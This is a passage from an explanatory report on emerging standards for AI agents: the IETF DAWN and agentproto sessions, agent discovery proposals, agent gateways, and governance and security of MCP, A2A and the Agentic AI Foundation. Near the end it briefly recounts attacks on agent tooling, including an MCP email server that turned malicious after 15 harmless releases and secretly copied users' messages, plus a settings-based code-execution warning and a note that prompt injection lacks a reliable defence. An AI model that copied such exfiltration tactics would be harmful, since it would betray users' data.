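Some of the proposals could be used in sequence. The diner's agent could use DNS-AID to find the booking agent's address, ANS to check who registered it and the A2A card to learn what it can do. Courtney and colleagues describe a similar division, in which a client uses DNS-AID to find where to connect and ANS to determine whether to trust the agent. Techzine reported that Infoblox, which wrote the first DNS-AID code, and GoDaddy, a co-author of ANS, promote the two proposals as complementary.

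ANS only partly addresses "whether to trust" an agent. Courtney and colleagues limit the system to identity and leave security audits and records of past behaviour to outside services. With both layers in place, the diner's agent would learn that the booking agent belongs to bistro.example and which version it claims to be, but not whether the restaurant charges unfair cancellation fees.

DNS-AID, AID and Verisign's records all locate an agent from a domain, so they do not form layers in this way. The industry has to settle on one, or clients have to support several.

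### The DAWN session in Vienna

The first attempt to bring this work into one group was the DAWN BoF on 21 July 2026. The name then stood for "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities", and the proposed scope was just as broad. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities* slides gave two main cases: an agent looking for another agent with particular capabilities, and a program looking for computing resources in a particular jurisdiction.

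Farrel argued that a decentralized system would protect the internet from dominance by one or a few providers. The ten proponents included people from Huawei, Nokia, Infoblox, Deutsche Telekom and China Mobile. Three of them, Jim Mozley, Nic Williams and Roland Schott, had also co-written DNS-AID, and Mozley was due to present the possible solutions and the draft charter. The request left the choice of protocol to the future working group.

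The chairs showed the room the four standard BoF questions and steered the discussion towards scope, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). The minutes record no vote, and the IETF session page lists a chat log but no poll results.

Eric Rescorla complained in the chat that the group would solve a problem "that is really easy" and had no plan for anything difficult. Looking up an address from a name is easy, because DNS already does it. Searching the whole internet for, say, an agent that can translate French into English is difficult. Pete Resnick thought that Rescorla was right if a lookup would return only an opaque identifier, but that there was real work to do if the answer included useful information about the agent.

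Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to exclude internet-wide discovery as "unsolvable" and stay within a single company or domain, where existing directory standards would cover much of the need. "Unsolvable" seems too strong, since search engines do something similar for web pages, although they rely on private indexes and ranking systems that an IETF protocol would not provide. Toerless Eckert suggested standardizing the data about agents so that anyone could collect it in a database and have an AI system answer complicated queries. This would leave the hard part to competing services and is probably the more realistic way to get internet-wide search.

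Participants also disputed the exclusion of trust from the proposed scope. Muhammad Usama Sardar said this made little sense if clients were to discover agents across the internet, where some might be malicious. Naveed Ihsanullah, who wrote the DNSid draft, asked the group to list the identity and accountability properties it would depend on, and to say who was responsible for them, before it began work on a protocol.

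Steven Mih, speaking as an implementer, pointed out that many agents have no domain name and asked the group not to treat them as second-class. Designs based on DNS inherently put such agents at a disadvantage.

Ted Hardie advised the group to look for proprietary systems that people already use and make them work together. Eliot Lear expected more than one solution and wanted a common way to evaluate the candidates, then some experience running them. Rescorla called the choice of DNS a "comically premature question".

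At the end of the BoF, Éric Vyncke, the area director responsible, was unsure whether the IETF would charter a group, but was "way more positive" than before. He had also given a timetable during the session, under which the steering group would discuss the charter in the autumn and the working group would be ready for the November meeting in San Francisco. A BoF cannot approve a charter, so Hayes's report in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that the IETF had declined to charter DAWN is misleading. APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026), an attendee's account, describes enough support to continue.

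The same attendee heard many participants in the DNS operations group object to putting detailed descriptions of agents into DNS. They worried about misuse of TXT records, extra traffic and the lack of agreed terms for describing what agents can do. DNS-AID partly avoids this objection because its records can point to a description stored elsewhere.

### From the session to a working group

By late August DAWN had become "Discovery of Agents With Names", and its draft charter no longer covered workloads in general. On 31 August Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group, blocked the charter. On the IETF ballot page, Danyliw asked how "between organizations" differed from the whole internet and what counted as minimum information about an agent. The draft also required DAWN only to "consider" some security properties, and Danyliw asked whether DAWN could then ignore them.

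The approved charter, in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), dates from 22 October and settles most of these points. It covers discovery in three settings:

- on a local network, such as all the agents in a shop;
- within an organization, such as all the agents that an employer offers its staff;
- between cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship, such as all the agents of example.org for its customers.

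The minimum information may include an agent's type, address, protocol and services. The group must protect all information exchanged from tampering. Internet-wide search, ranking, identity management and most questions of trust are out of scope. All communication after the first discovery step is also out of scope; the agentproto proposal covers it.

DAWN's charter would help only some of the restaurant's customers find its booking agent. A diner already in the dining room could find it through the local network, and a regular customer's agent could find it over the internet. A traveller who has never heard of the restaurant would need a search service that DAWN won't specify, and a first-time customer may not have the "trust relationship" that the charter requires. The charter may still close a gap in DNS-AID, because finding all of an organization's agents would need a common format for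 the list.

The charter requires the group to consider DNS and mDNS, a version of DNS that devices use to find each other on a local network, but leaves the choice of design open. It also allows more than one protocol, possibly one for each setting. Separate protocols for a shop's Wi-Fi and the public internet would be a reasonable division of labour, but if the IETF approved two protocols for the same lookup, it would be endorsing fragmentation.

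The group was approved in time for the November meeting, as Vyncke had hoped. The August draft on the IETF charter page set December 2027 as the milestone for sending the group's protocol to the steering group.

DAWN has at least given rival authors a common place to submit their work. Nemethi's September draft has "dawn" in its file name, unlike an earlier AID draft. *A Framework for Agent Discovery in DAWN* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a two-layer system in which agents announce themselves on the local network without setup. *Gap Analysis and Applicability Statement for Discovery Protocols* (Moussa and Akhavain, 2026) compares existing mechanisms with DAWN's requirements, which is close to the evaluation Lear asked for.

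### The parallel route through the Linux Foundation

While the IETF was still debating whether to form a group, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a DNS-AID project on 27 May, the same day Mozley and colleagues posted the new version of their draft. The project provides ready-to-use software for developers, including a code library and a command-line tool. According to Help Net Security, the software already works with DNS services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, among others. The project's first members included Cloudflare, GoDaddy and the Internet Systems Consortium, which maintains widely used DNS software.

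The Linux Foundation hosts DNS-AID's code, while the specification is an IETF draft. *DNS-based Agent Identification and Discovery*, the software's page, states that the project does not define the specification and that the IETF draft is authoritative. If developers keep to this rule, the arrangement should speed up the work, because the IETF gets evidence from running code and the Linux Foundation has no rival text to maintain.

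The software's launch comes more than 18 months before DAWN's planned protocol. If large DNS providers deploy DNS-AID in the meantime, DAWN will face pressure to adopt it even if another design is better. Early users may also have to change their records, because the draft's new SVCB fields still need official code numbers and the IETF could alter the fields before assigning them.

ANS followed in June. Riley (2026) reported the move on 23 June in *Linux Foundation extends DNS to AI agents with new Agent Name Service*, but Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service* presented it as a plan. The April ANS draft is labelled an independent submission, a route to publication that requires neither a working group nor IETF consensus. DAWN could not take over most of the draft because DAWN's charter excludes identity management and trust evaluation.

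The Linux Foundation route therefore separates ANS from the IETF's discovery work more than it separates DNS-AID from that work. ANS and DAWN's protocol could still be compatible, because ANS can verify an agent that a client found by another method. But DAWN could finish a protocol that has no way to use an ANS registration, and ANS could come to depend on DNS records that DAWN doesn't use. GoDaddy, Infoblox and other companies active on both sides have a commercial reason to prevent this. Neither the DAWN charter nor the ANS draft makes anyone responsible for checking that the two are compatible.

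## A common protocol for agent communication: the agentproto proposal

DAWN's work ends once one agent has found another. The agentproto proposal covers how agents from different companies then keep an exchange going through long waits, interruptions and lost connections. The IETF request for the July BoF lists nine proponents, most of them from Cisco, Alibaba, Nokia, Huawei and China Mobile.

The proponents narrowed their plan before Vienna. In January Raggett listed three planned documents: an informational framework, a session protocol, and a protocol that agents would use to work together on tasks. By July the proponents had dropped the task protocol, which overlapped heavily with A2A, and replaced it with a set of informational documents on use cases, gaps and requirements. They now intended the framework for the standards track. Their draft charter treated A2A and MCP as existing protocols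 that could run on top of the new session protocol.

### A layer between the agent protocols and the transport

Engineers usually describe network communication in layers. A transport protocol moves data between machines, and an application protocol defines what the data means. In the proponents' design, MCP and A2A belong to the application layer. The transport could be QUIC, a recent IETF protocol that carries many separate streams of data over one connection, or one of several related protocols. The agentproto session layer would sit between the application and transport layers.

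A session here is a shared record of who is taking part in an interaction, which tasks are open and which messages belong to which task. Under the draft charter, which the proponents included in their slides on the IETF site, agents could open, update and end a session, and recover it after a network or server failure. A session could have more than two participants and carry voice, chat and large files at the same time, although the acceptable delay differs for each. Someone who interrupts a talking agent expects it to stop at once, but a file can arrive a few seconds late without causing a problem.

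Hesham Moussa and Arashmid Akhavain, both from Huawei, presented a longer list of requirements. Sessions would form a tree, in which each subtask has its own branch and receives only the context it needs. A failure in one branch should not spread to the others. An agent that crashes should be able to reload its context and rejoin, and the system should detect when agents are stuck in a loop. Moussa and Akhavain argued that MCP, A2A and Agntcy each handle sessions differently, which causes fragmentation without a common layer.

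Zaheduzzaman Sarker of Nokia, another proponent, wrote in the meeting's chat that this was a session bound to the transport protocol, not a separate session layer. The slides showed a separate layer and included a call for a new one, so the audience got two accounts of the central idea.

### Cancelling the hotel and keeping the flight

The proponents illustrated the gap with a business trip. Suppose a traveller's agent gives the job to a travel agency's agent, which asks an airline's agent for a flight and a hotel's agent for a room. While they are still working, the traveller says: cancel the hotel, keep the flight. Several things then have to happen:

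1. The traveller's agent works out which open task the instruction refers to.
2. It sends the cancellation to the agency's agent, which passes it to the hotel's agent. The traveller's agent may never have been in direct contact with the hotel.
3. The cancellation overtakes whatever else is using the connection, such as a large file of room photos.
4. Work on the hotel stops, and work on the flight continues.

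The proponents argued that no existing transport can do all this. HTTP is stateless and does not define a session that begins and ends. WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open between a browser and a server, has no priorities and no way to close one part of an exchange while leaving the rest running. Media over QUIC (MoQ), a protocol the IETF is developing for live media, looked promising to them, but it does not define agents.

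The claim about HTTP is too strong. Online shops have tracked baskets over HTTP for decades by giving each visitor an identifier, which the shop's software looks up. A travel site can use the same method to cancel a confirmed room with one request. Cancelling is harder halfway through a job that several companies share, because each may use its own identifiers and may not know what the others have already done.

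A backup slide had a better example, in which a traveller who has asked for a trip to three cities changes the plan to two cities over the same period. The agents now have to find out which flights and hotels they had already booked for the dropped city, whether anyone has paid, and how to lengthen the other stays. With a shared session record, they could answer most of those questions, but an agent would still have to ask the traveller which city to drop.

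The draft charter left the choice of transport open, but half of the 12 documents on the IETF page of related drafts have MoQ in their title or file name. In one of them, Jennings and colleagues propose carrying MCP over MoQ. Arnaud Taddei, who otherwise criticized the proposal, wanted the group to concentrate on this combination of voice, video and data.

### The framework and the groups it depends on

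The framework document would explain how sessions work with discovery, identity, permission and transport. Agentproto would design only the session protocol. Extensions for agents' permissions would go to the OAuth group, and extensions for agents' own identity would go to WIMSE. The groups responsible for QUIC, MoQ and WebTransport would handle changes to transport, and DAWN would handle discovery.

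Dapeng Liu of Alibaba and Moussa presented a procedure for this. Agentproto would identify a gap and present the requirement to the group that owns the protocol. That group would decide what to do, and agentproto would use the result. For example, if the hotel's agent needed a token that allowed one cancellation and nothing else, and OAuth had no suitable way to express that, agentproto would take the problem to the OAuth group and wait.

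This arrangement avoids two competing versions of OAuth, but it gives agentproto no power over the groups it relies on. The chairs wrote in their slides that agentproto could "reference and coordinate with" other work but could not direct it. According to the IETF minutes, Kathleen Moriarty asked whether the OAuth community was represented in the room and noted that people had already found OAuth a poor fit for agents. Stephen Farrell thought the permissions agents would have to pass around were very complicated, and that nobody had built a working example showing they could do so safely. He suggested dropping the framework, waiting for others to build such an example, and then deciding which gaps to fill.

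Others feared the framework would go unused. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier framework RFC that was arguably never deployed. But he thought the new one would be worthwhile if it led to even one or two working building blocks, and that writing down an implicit framework can expose what is missing. Grace Rachmany found the session work clear but the framework hard to grasp. Charles Eckel, the area director responsible, replied that the framework would explain how to combine the session protocol with the other building blocks. Brian Trammell would have kept it only as a reference for terminology. That would take less work to write and be less likely to delay the session protocol, but it would give up the search for gaps, which is the framework's most important use.

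### Disputes over the session layer

Maxwell Gerber asked how a new session layer would interact with MCP, which was about to become stateless. The new version of MCP, released five days after the BoF, removed the header that identified a session. Thomas McCarthy-Howe replied that the change made no difference to a layer underneath MCP. Rosenberg argued that MCP's trouble with sessions was evidence that a new protocol was needed. Sessions tend to tie a user to one server, but when a service runs on hundreds of servers, it is convenient if any of them can answer the next request. Rosenberg said a protocol could provide the basic session functions without this drawback.

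Rosenberg may be right, but MCP's developers could equally have dropped sessions because most tool calls, such as a request for tomorrow's weather, don't need them. Rosenberg's reading would be more likely if developers using the stateless version were each rebuilding sessions in their own code, but the minutes record no evidence of this.

A2A challenges the proposal more directly. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that it already has a context identifier, shared by agents working towards the same objective, and identifiers for tasks and their results. If all four agents in the business trip used A2A, the agency's agent could cancel the hotel task by name without affecting the flight task. The gap is therefore narrower than the proponents' slides suggested. A2A mainly leaves open how to handle interruptions that have to overtake other data, and interactions that mix A2A with other protocols or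 with live voice. Trammell proposed that the IETF define what a context identifier means in a way that A2A and other protocols could adopt.

Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on an IETF layer when both already handled sessions and context at scale. Only those communities can answer this, since it is partly about their incentives. Liu reported that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the draft charter, which suggests some interest in cooperation but is far from a commitment to use the result. Dan Druta wanted the charter to reassure companies that they would not have to "rip and replace" what they had installed.

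Richard Barnes suspected that applications should handle pausing and resuming an interaction. None of the five core internet protocols Barnes named, including HTTP and the protocol for sending email, can do this. Mark Nottingham similarly asked why building context into the protocol was better than letting the programs at each end manage it. George Fletcher said the problem did not seem specific to AI. Lionel Morand of Huawei accepted that other software might need context management too, but argued that agents provided concrete cases to start from.

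The closest precedent is the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up internet phone calls and lets a caller put one on hold. Ted Hardie observed that SIP is mostly active at the start of a call, and asked whether the new protocol would be too. Moussa expected it to remain active throughout, so that participants could join and leave. This is a real difference from SIP, but means more work for every program that supports the new protocol.

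Several speakers complained that nobody had defined "agent". The draft charter described an "autonomous, adaptive intelligent software system" that uses AI models to complete a specific task. Mike Blanche still found the term very unclear, and Muhammad Jadoon asked for a definition before the group defined its problems. Morand promised one in a later draft, and Sam Betts said the Agentic AI Foundation was working on terms the IETF could adopt. The definition may not matter much for a session protocol, because a cancellation works the same way whether or not the program that sends it is intelligent. It matters more for rules that apply only to agents, such as the charter's suggestion that an agent may need an identity separate from its user's.

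### From sessions to context

Hardie offered the most influential alternative of the meeting, describing the work as less about sessions than about "context propagation". This means that information about a task has to follow it as it passes between people, agents and devices. A phone call normally ends when the participants hang up, but a task such as a business trip may begin on a laptop, continue by voice from a taxi and involve a hotel agent that joins two days later. Each participant needs to know what has already happened.

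Hardie proposed that the charter describe a signalling protocol for setting up and managing this flow of context. It would work across companies, with more than two participants, and with text, voice and other media. The draft charter had all the documents proceeding in parallel, but Hardie wanted the group to write the framework first. Writing it first might persuade MCP and A2A developers that the IETF did not intend to replace their protocols.

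Rosenberg welcomed the idea and said such a protocol would let a program start a context, add text or live audio and video to it, pause it, resume it and move it between devices. The same protocol could serve users, agents and tools. Farrell agreed that a smaller scope might help, but was not sure the rest of the world would pay attention.

Trammell warned that the new name would confuse AI researchers, who usually use "context" to mean the text a model works from when it produces an answer. Trammell preferred to look for the smallest useful set of functions, perhaps a shared identifier and a few simple rules for passing it between programs. Artur Hecker wanted to keep the content of the context out of the protocol entirely, so that the protocol would carry a short description and pointers to blocks of data it does not interpret. Hecker said the group would never finish otherwise.

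Hecker's version seems the most practical, because airlines, hotels and hospitals will not agree on one structure for everything an agent might need to know. But it leaves a privacy problem. The hotel's agent needs the dates of the stay but not the traveller's passport number, which the airline may require. Jennings suggested dividing the context into parts and letting each agent see only some of them. This would again involve permissions, and therefore the OAuth group.

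### What the draft charter left out

The proponents' summary of the charter listed discovery first among the excluded subjects. The full charter text in the same slides did not exclude it, but sent questions about discovery to other parts of the IETF. The text did include communication between humans and agents, a year after Rosenberg and Jennings had seen no clear need for new standards there. A reader could reasonably have been unsure where the group's work would end.

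The text also excluded the design of AI models and user interfaces, standards for how agents plan or make decisions, and "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating (producing false information). The group could still limit the damage from hallucinations by including a user confirmation step in the protocol. If an agent invented a cancellation request, for instance, the traveller could reject it before the hotel gave the room away.

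Altanai Bisht, who objected to the blanket exclusion, wanted audit signals that would help applications detect fake calls or synthetic media, but did not expect the group to solve deepfakes. In the travel example, a hotel's phone system might receive a signal that the caller's voice is machine-generated. The charter could accommodate this without addressing all of agent behaviour, since it already called for the framework to describe what evidence agents' operations require. However, the signal would help most with honest agents, because a fraudulent caller could omit or falsify it.

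Nobody took on the problem of lasting ownership of agents, although Ihsanullah asked about it. The charter gave auditing as a reason for agents to have their own identity, but it relied on WIMSE and OAuth credentials, which identify a running program, not its owner. In the chat, Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would cover ownership so that courcould assign legal liability, and said that the American Bar Association was interested. The minutes record no reply to either question. If the hotel disputed the cancellation three months later, its records might contain a credential that was valid at the time but had since expired, and nothing to show which company was responsible for the agent.

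### The show of hands

At the end of the session the chairs put seven standard questions to the room, plus one on implementation.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
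| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The question about forming a group referred only to a charter *based on* the draft, so people could reject the scope and still vote for a group. If the same people answered both questions, at least 68 did so, presumably because they expected the charter to change. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, also warned against confusing "correct" with "complete", since some people may have voted no on the scope because they wanted to add something. It is therefore unclear from the votes whether participants wanted a smaller or larger scope, although more of the recorded comments favoured a smaller one.

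In the poll, 42 people said they were willing to implement the protocols, about a third as many as offered to write or review documents. That would be more than enough for the two independent implementations that an Internet Standard requires. A few developers who maintain MCP or A2A would matter more to the protocol's prospects than several dozen people whose software has no users, but the poll did not record who the implementers worked for.

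The show of hands was not binding, and the chairs still had to confirm any consensus on a mailing list. At most 210 people answered any one question, while the IETF (2026) counted 1,224 participants on site and 555 online during the week. The minutes are marked as a draft, and the names and affiliations in them are provisional. Co-chair Orie Steele compiled them with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from the note-takers' text, the chat and the slides.

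### DMSC and the agent gateway

DMSC, which had its own BoF the same week, would put an intermediary between agents. The May proposal on the IETF site describes a network of "agent gateways". An agent would tell its local gateway what it can do, and gateways would exchange this information. When an agent needed help, its gateway would choose a suitable agent and forward the request to it. Telecom and cloud companies could watch the traffic and apply their policies at the gateway. The six proponents included people from China Telecom, Huawei, Alibaba and IBM, and many of their use cases came from plans for 6G mobile networks.

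In the travel example, the hotel chain could run a gateway that accepts the cancellation and passes it to whichever agent is now handling the booking. The traveller's agent would not need to know if the chain had replaced that agent. But the gateway's operator could see who was dealing with whom and decide which agents received requests. Agentproto does not require a gateway, although its sessions could probably pass through one.

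The proponents argued for a standard on the grounds that companies had already built incompatible gateways. Their slides, IETF's *Future DMSC works when compared with the industry practices*, compared the design with Agntcy and with Google's agent gateway, which enforces access rules and screens for prompt injection. A company running a gateway like Google's needs an IETF standard only if the gateway has to work with another company's agents or gateways. *Deployment Scenarios and Gap Analysis for AI Agent Gateway* (Dunbar, Wang and Liu, 2026) examined which benefits a gateway could provide that direct contact between agents could not.

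DMSC overlapped with several other efforts. Choosing agents by capability is close to discovery, and setting up trust between gateways involves identity and permission. *Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration(DMSC)* (Wang, 2026) had requested a BoF in February with a scope that already included registration, discovery and routing, but the IETF declined. The May proposal asked for a session that could lead to a working group, and the IETF allowed a July session without that possibility. The agenda on the IETF site set aside time at the start for "overlap guardrails" with agentproto, DAWN, OAuth, WIMSE and others. The speakers were to establish where a gateway was necessary rather than merely convenient, and then match its functions to existing groups.

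The BoF therefore could not have produced a charter. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, describes its outcome as a "quiet exit", but the same article wrongly reports that the IETF had chartered agentproto, so the description deserves little weight. Support for the two proposals overlapped. Morand was a proponent of both, and people from Alibaba and Huawei were involved in each.

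### Agentproto after Vienna

At the end of the agentproto session, Eckel confirmed that the discussion would get a new mailing list and invited further changes to the charter. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco asked for a fixed comment period so the work would not lose momentum before the next meeting. Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework, given how fast AI was developing.

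The IETF does not appear to have chartered agentproto by early December 2026, more than four months after the BoF. DAWN, which met two days earlier in the same week, had its charter by 22 October. Individuals have kept revising their drafts, but without a charter there is no agentproto working group to adopt them. The drafts that the proponents posted in early July will expire in January 2027 unless their authors renew them.

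## Protocols run by industry: MCP, A2A and the Agentic AI Foundation

The IETF has no authority over MCP and A2A, the protocols that agentproto would have to fit underneath. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation fund in which eight companies hold nearly all the seats.

### How competitors came to share two protocols

Anthropic built MCP for its own teams and released it in November 2024. Connecting five AI applications to twenty tools can take 100 separate pieces of software without a common protocol, but only 25 with one, because each application and each tool has to support the protocol only once. OpenAI, a direct competitor, adopted MCP in March 2025 (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*). By December, MCP also worked with Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A company that wanted its tool to work with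 all these products then had little reason to support another protocol.

Communication between agents started with two rival protocols. IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, and Google released A2A a month later. Both companies soon gave their protocols to the Linux Foundation. *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) announced on 29 August that the two protocols would merge. IBM's team wound down work on ACP and promised its users a migration path, and Kate Blair of IBM joined A2A's steering committee.

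On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new AAIF, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project, and Block contributed goose, a program for running agents. A2A stayed elsewhere in the Linux Foundation until 17 August 2026, when it moved to the AAIF, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported.

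Most developers add MCP to a program through a software development kit (SDK), a code library. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) put downloads of the Python and TypeScript kits at more than 97 million a month. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million, and the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion across all the main kits. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often download the same library again each time they rebuild a program, but a fourfold rise in a year suggests rapid growth.

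Counts of MCP servers vary. Anthropic counted over 10,000 active public servers in December 2025, while a survey cited by Bucknall and colleagues found more than 70,000 potential servers in February 2026. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

A2A's adoption is usually measured by the number of organizations that support it. That number rose from more than 50 in April 2025 to over 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An organization can support a protocol without using it much, so products that use A2A are better evidence of adoption. Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses it to hand tasks to agents inside other apps, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*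 (2026) describes.

### Seats and vetoes at the AAIF

The AAIF sells membership in tiers. Its charter allows no more than eight platinum members, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held those places since the launch. The AAIF's price list gives a platinum fee of $350,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation but marks the tier "Not Available". Gold membership costs $200,000, and silver costs between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on the number of employees. Universities, non-profits and public bodies can join free as associates, without a vote. In May 2026 the new associates included Consumer Reports and the US Army, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

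A governing board controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. Each platinum member appoints one person to it, and the gold members together elect one, currently Zhong Wu of Shopify. The membership announcements add up to 40 gold members by May 2026. At list prices, the gold members would pay a total of $8 million for their one seat, while the platinum members would pay $2.8 million for eight.

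Other Linux Foundation funds give smaller members more say than the AAIF does. Bucknall and colleagues compare the AAIF with the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts widely used cloud software, and the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts a library for building AI models.

| Board seats | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | One each, with at most eight members | One each, no cap | One each, no cap |
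| Gold members | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Two committee chairs and two elected developers | One associate member and one technical representative |
| Result for 40 gold members | 1 seat | 3 seats | 13 seats |

The AAIF also has a technical committee, which defines the requirements for new projects. It has one representative from each platinum member and none from the other tiers. Anyone may watch its meetings, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Members of every tier may join the AAIF's working groups, whose subjects include identity and security, but these groups can only make proposals to the board and the committee.

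For the first three years, platinum members that contributed projects can veto changes to the charter, new policies, new projects and any increase in the platinum cap. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. If the period began at the launch, it will end in December 2028. Until then, any one of the three could block a second seat for gold members, even if a majority of the board voted for it.

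### Control of MCP

The board doesn't write the MCP specification. When Anthropic donated the protocol, it said MCP's governance would "remain unchanged", and two lead maintainers still have the final say. Under MCP's governance rules, they appoint and remove the six core maintainers, who steer the specification from day to day, and can veto any of their decisions. MCP's *Contributor Ladder* describes the lead role as "held for life".

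MCP's current lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work at Anthropic. Delimarsky took the role in April 2026, when Clare Liguori of AWS became a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Bucknall and colleagues write that all of MCP's leaders work for the AAIF's eight platinum members. The project's rules give positions to individuals, not companies. According to an earlier Model Context Protocol proposal, this should prevent any single organization from taking control. A lead maintainer who left Anthropic could keep the position, but the rule doesn't stop one company from employing both lead maintainers.

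Some people also hold roles in both MCP and the AAIF. One MCP lead maintainer chairs the AAIF's technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is a core maintainer and sits on both the committee and the board.

Bucknall and colleagues worry about what the rules would permit, such as blocking a feature that helps a competitor, but they don't claim that anyone has abused these powers. Suppose someone proposed a standard way to export a user's connected tools from one AI assistant to another. It would help people leave Claude, and two Anthropic employees could veto it. Under the rules, they should explain their reasoning in public, but nobody could overrule them.

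The paper overstates two points. It claims that only two people can decide to make MCP more accountable. Only the lead maintainers can propose a change to the governance rules, but two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation company that holds the project must both approve it. The paper also finds no way for the community to remove a lead maintainer. The contributor rules do allow the project to revoke a role for misconduct or long inactivity, but they don't identify who would review a lead maintainer, and they offer no remedy for bad decisions. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with no fixed term, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

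### The IETF's nominating committee

Each year the IETF draws ten people at random from volunteers who meet certain conditions, such as having attended three of the last five meetings. They form the Nominating Committee (NomCom), which appoints people to the steering group, the Internet Architecture Board and other leadership bodies, mostly for two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, the IETF draws a recall committee in the same way, which can remove a leader if three-quarters of its members agree.

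A company can't buy a seat under this system, but it can employ many of the people entered in the draw. Bucknall and colleagues report that companies pay staff to work on standards full-time, and that contributors from a few companies proposed many key protocols. In one analysis they cite, the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of RFC drafts from 2010 to 2019. Other critics describe a confrontational culture that keeps non-profit organizations out.

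These findings show that the IETF is less open in practice than on paper, but they don't make it equivalent to the AAIF. A tenth of contributors write roughly a third of the drafts, which is a fairly mild imbalance for volunteer work, and authors still have to get their drafts past a working group and the steering group. A company that wants more influence at the IETF can send more engineers, but it can't buy a platinum seat at the AAIF unless a member leaves or the board raises the cap.

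### The cost of adding security later

Bucknall and colleagues also argue that a protocol with weak security becomes harder to fix as more people use it. This is partly because developers have to change working systems without interrupting service, and for a while the new version has to work with the old one. Attackers can target the old version for as long as anyone supports it.

Other obstacles are economic. If restaurants could require signed requests from booking agents, the first restaurant to do so would turn away every customer whose agent doesn't sign, and agent makers would see little point in adding signatures for one restaurant. Everybody might be safer if they all switched, but each loses by going first. People also get used to the cost of the insecure version and resist paying more, even if they would have accepted the higher cost at the start.

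The web's move to encryption shows how long a standard can take to be adopted. The IETF published a standard for encrypted web traffic, HTTPS, in 2000. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default, because certificates cost money and HTTPS was difficult to set up. Adoption became widespread after a free certificate service opened, browsers began to warn users about insecure sites and the US government required encryption on federal websites. DNSSEC has spread even more slowly, with adoption still below 10% about two decades after its introduction. This is a problem for DNS-AID and other agent-discovery designs that use DNSSEC to detect forged records.

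MCP has already had similar trouble. In March 2025 its developers added optional authorization through OAuth, which at first relied on dynamic client registration, in which an application registers itself with a server when it first connects. Many server developers lacked the expertise to set this up safely. A study that Bucknall and colleagues cite found a flaw in 96.6% of the servers it tested, and some flaws let attackers intercept the codes used to grant access. In November 2025 MCP's developers switched to a method in which an application identifies itself with the web address of a document describing it. They kept the old method as a fallback for existing software.

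A second case concerns MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. To start one, an application passes a command from its settings directly to the operating system. In April 2026 the company OX Security warned that anyone who could alter the settings could run any program. One proposed fix would have let applications start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the protocol is designed on the assumption that the settings are trustworthy, and application developers are responsible for protecting them. This position is defensible, since someone who can edit a program's settings often has other ways to compromise the computer. But the fix would also have stopped every existing server of this kind from starting until its developer updated it, and each new server will add to that disruption.

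These cases show that compatibility already affects MCP's security, but Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured an overall security deficit. The comparison with the internet is also limited, because web encryption existed for two decades before most sites used it, whereas nobody has a reliable defence against prompt injection that MCP's designers could have built in at the start. In another incident, the developer of an unofficial MCP email server released 15 harmless versions, then added code that secretly copied users' messages to an outside address. Stronger sign-in would not have prevented this, but scanning each new version might have. The official directory of MCP servers had postponed such scans.

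### Small leadership and security fixes

Bucknall and colleagues recognize that their two arguments are in tension. A small group may be able to fix security problems faster because it doesn't need everyone affected to agree. Block (2025) made a similar case when it helped found the AAIF, promising to keep governance "small and responsive".

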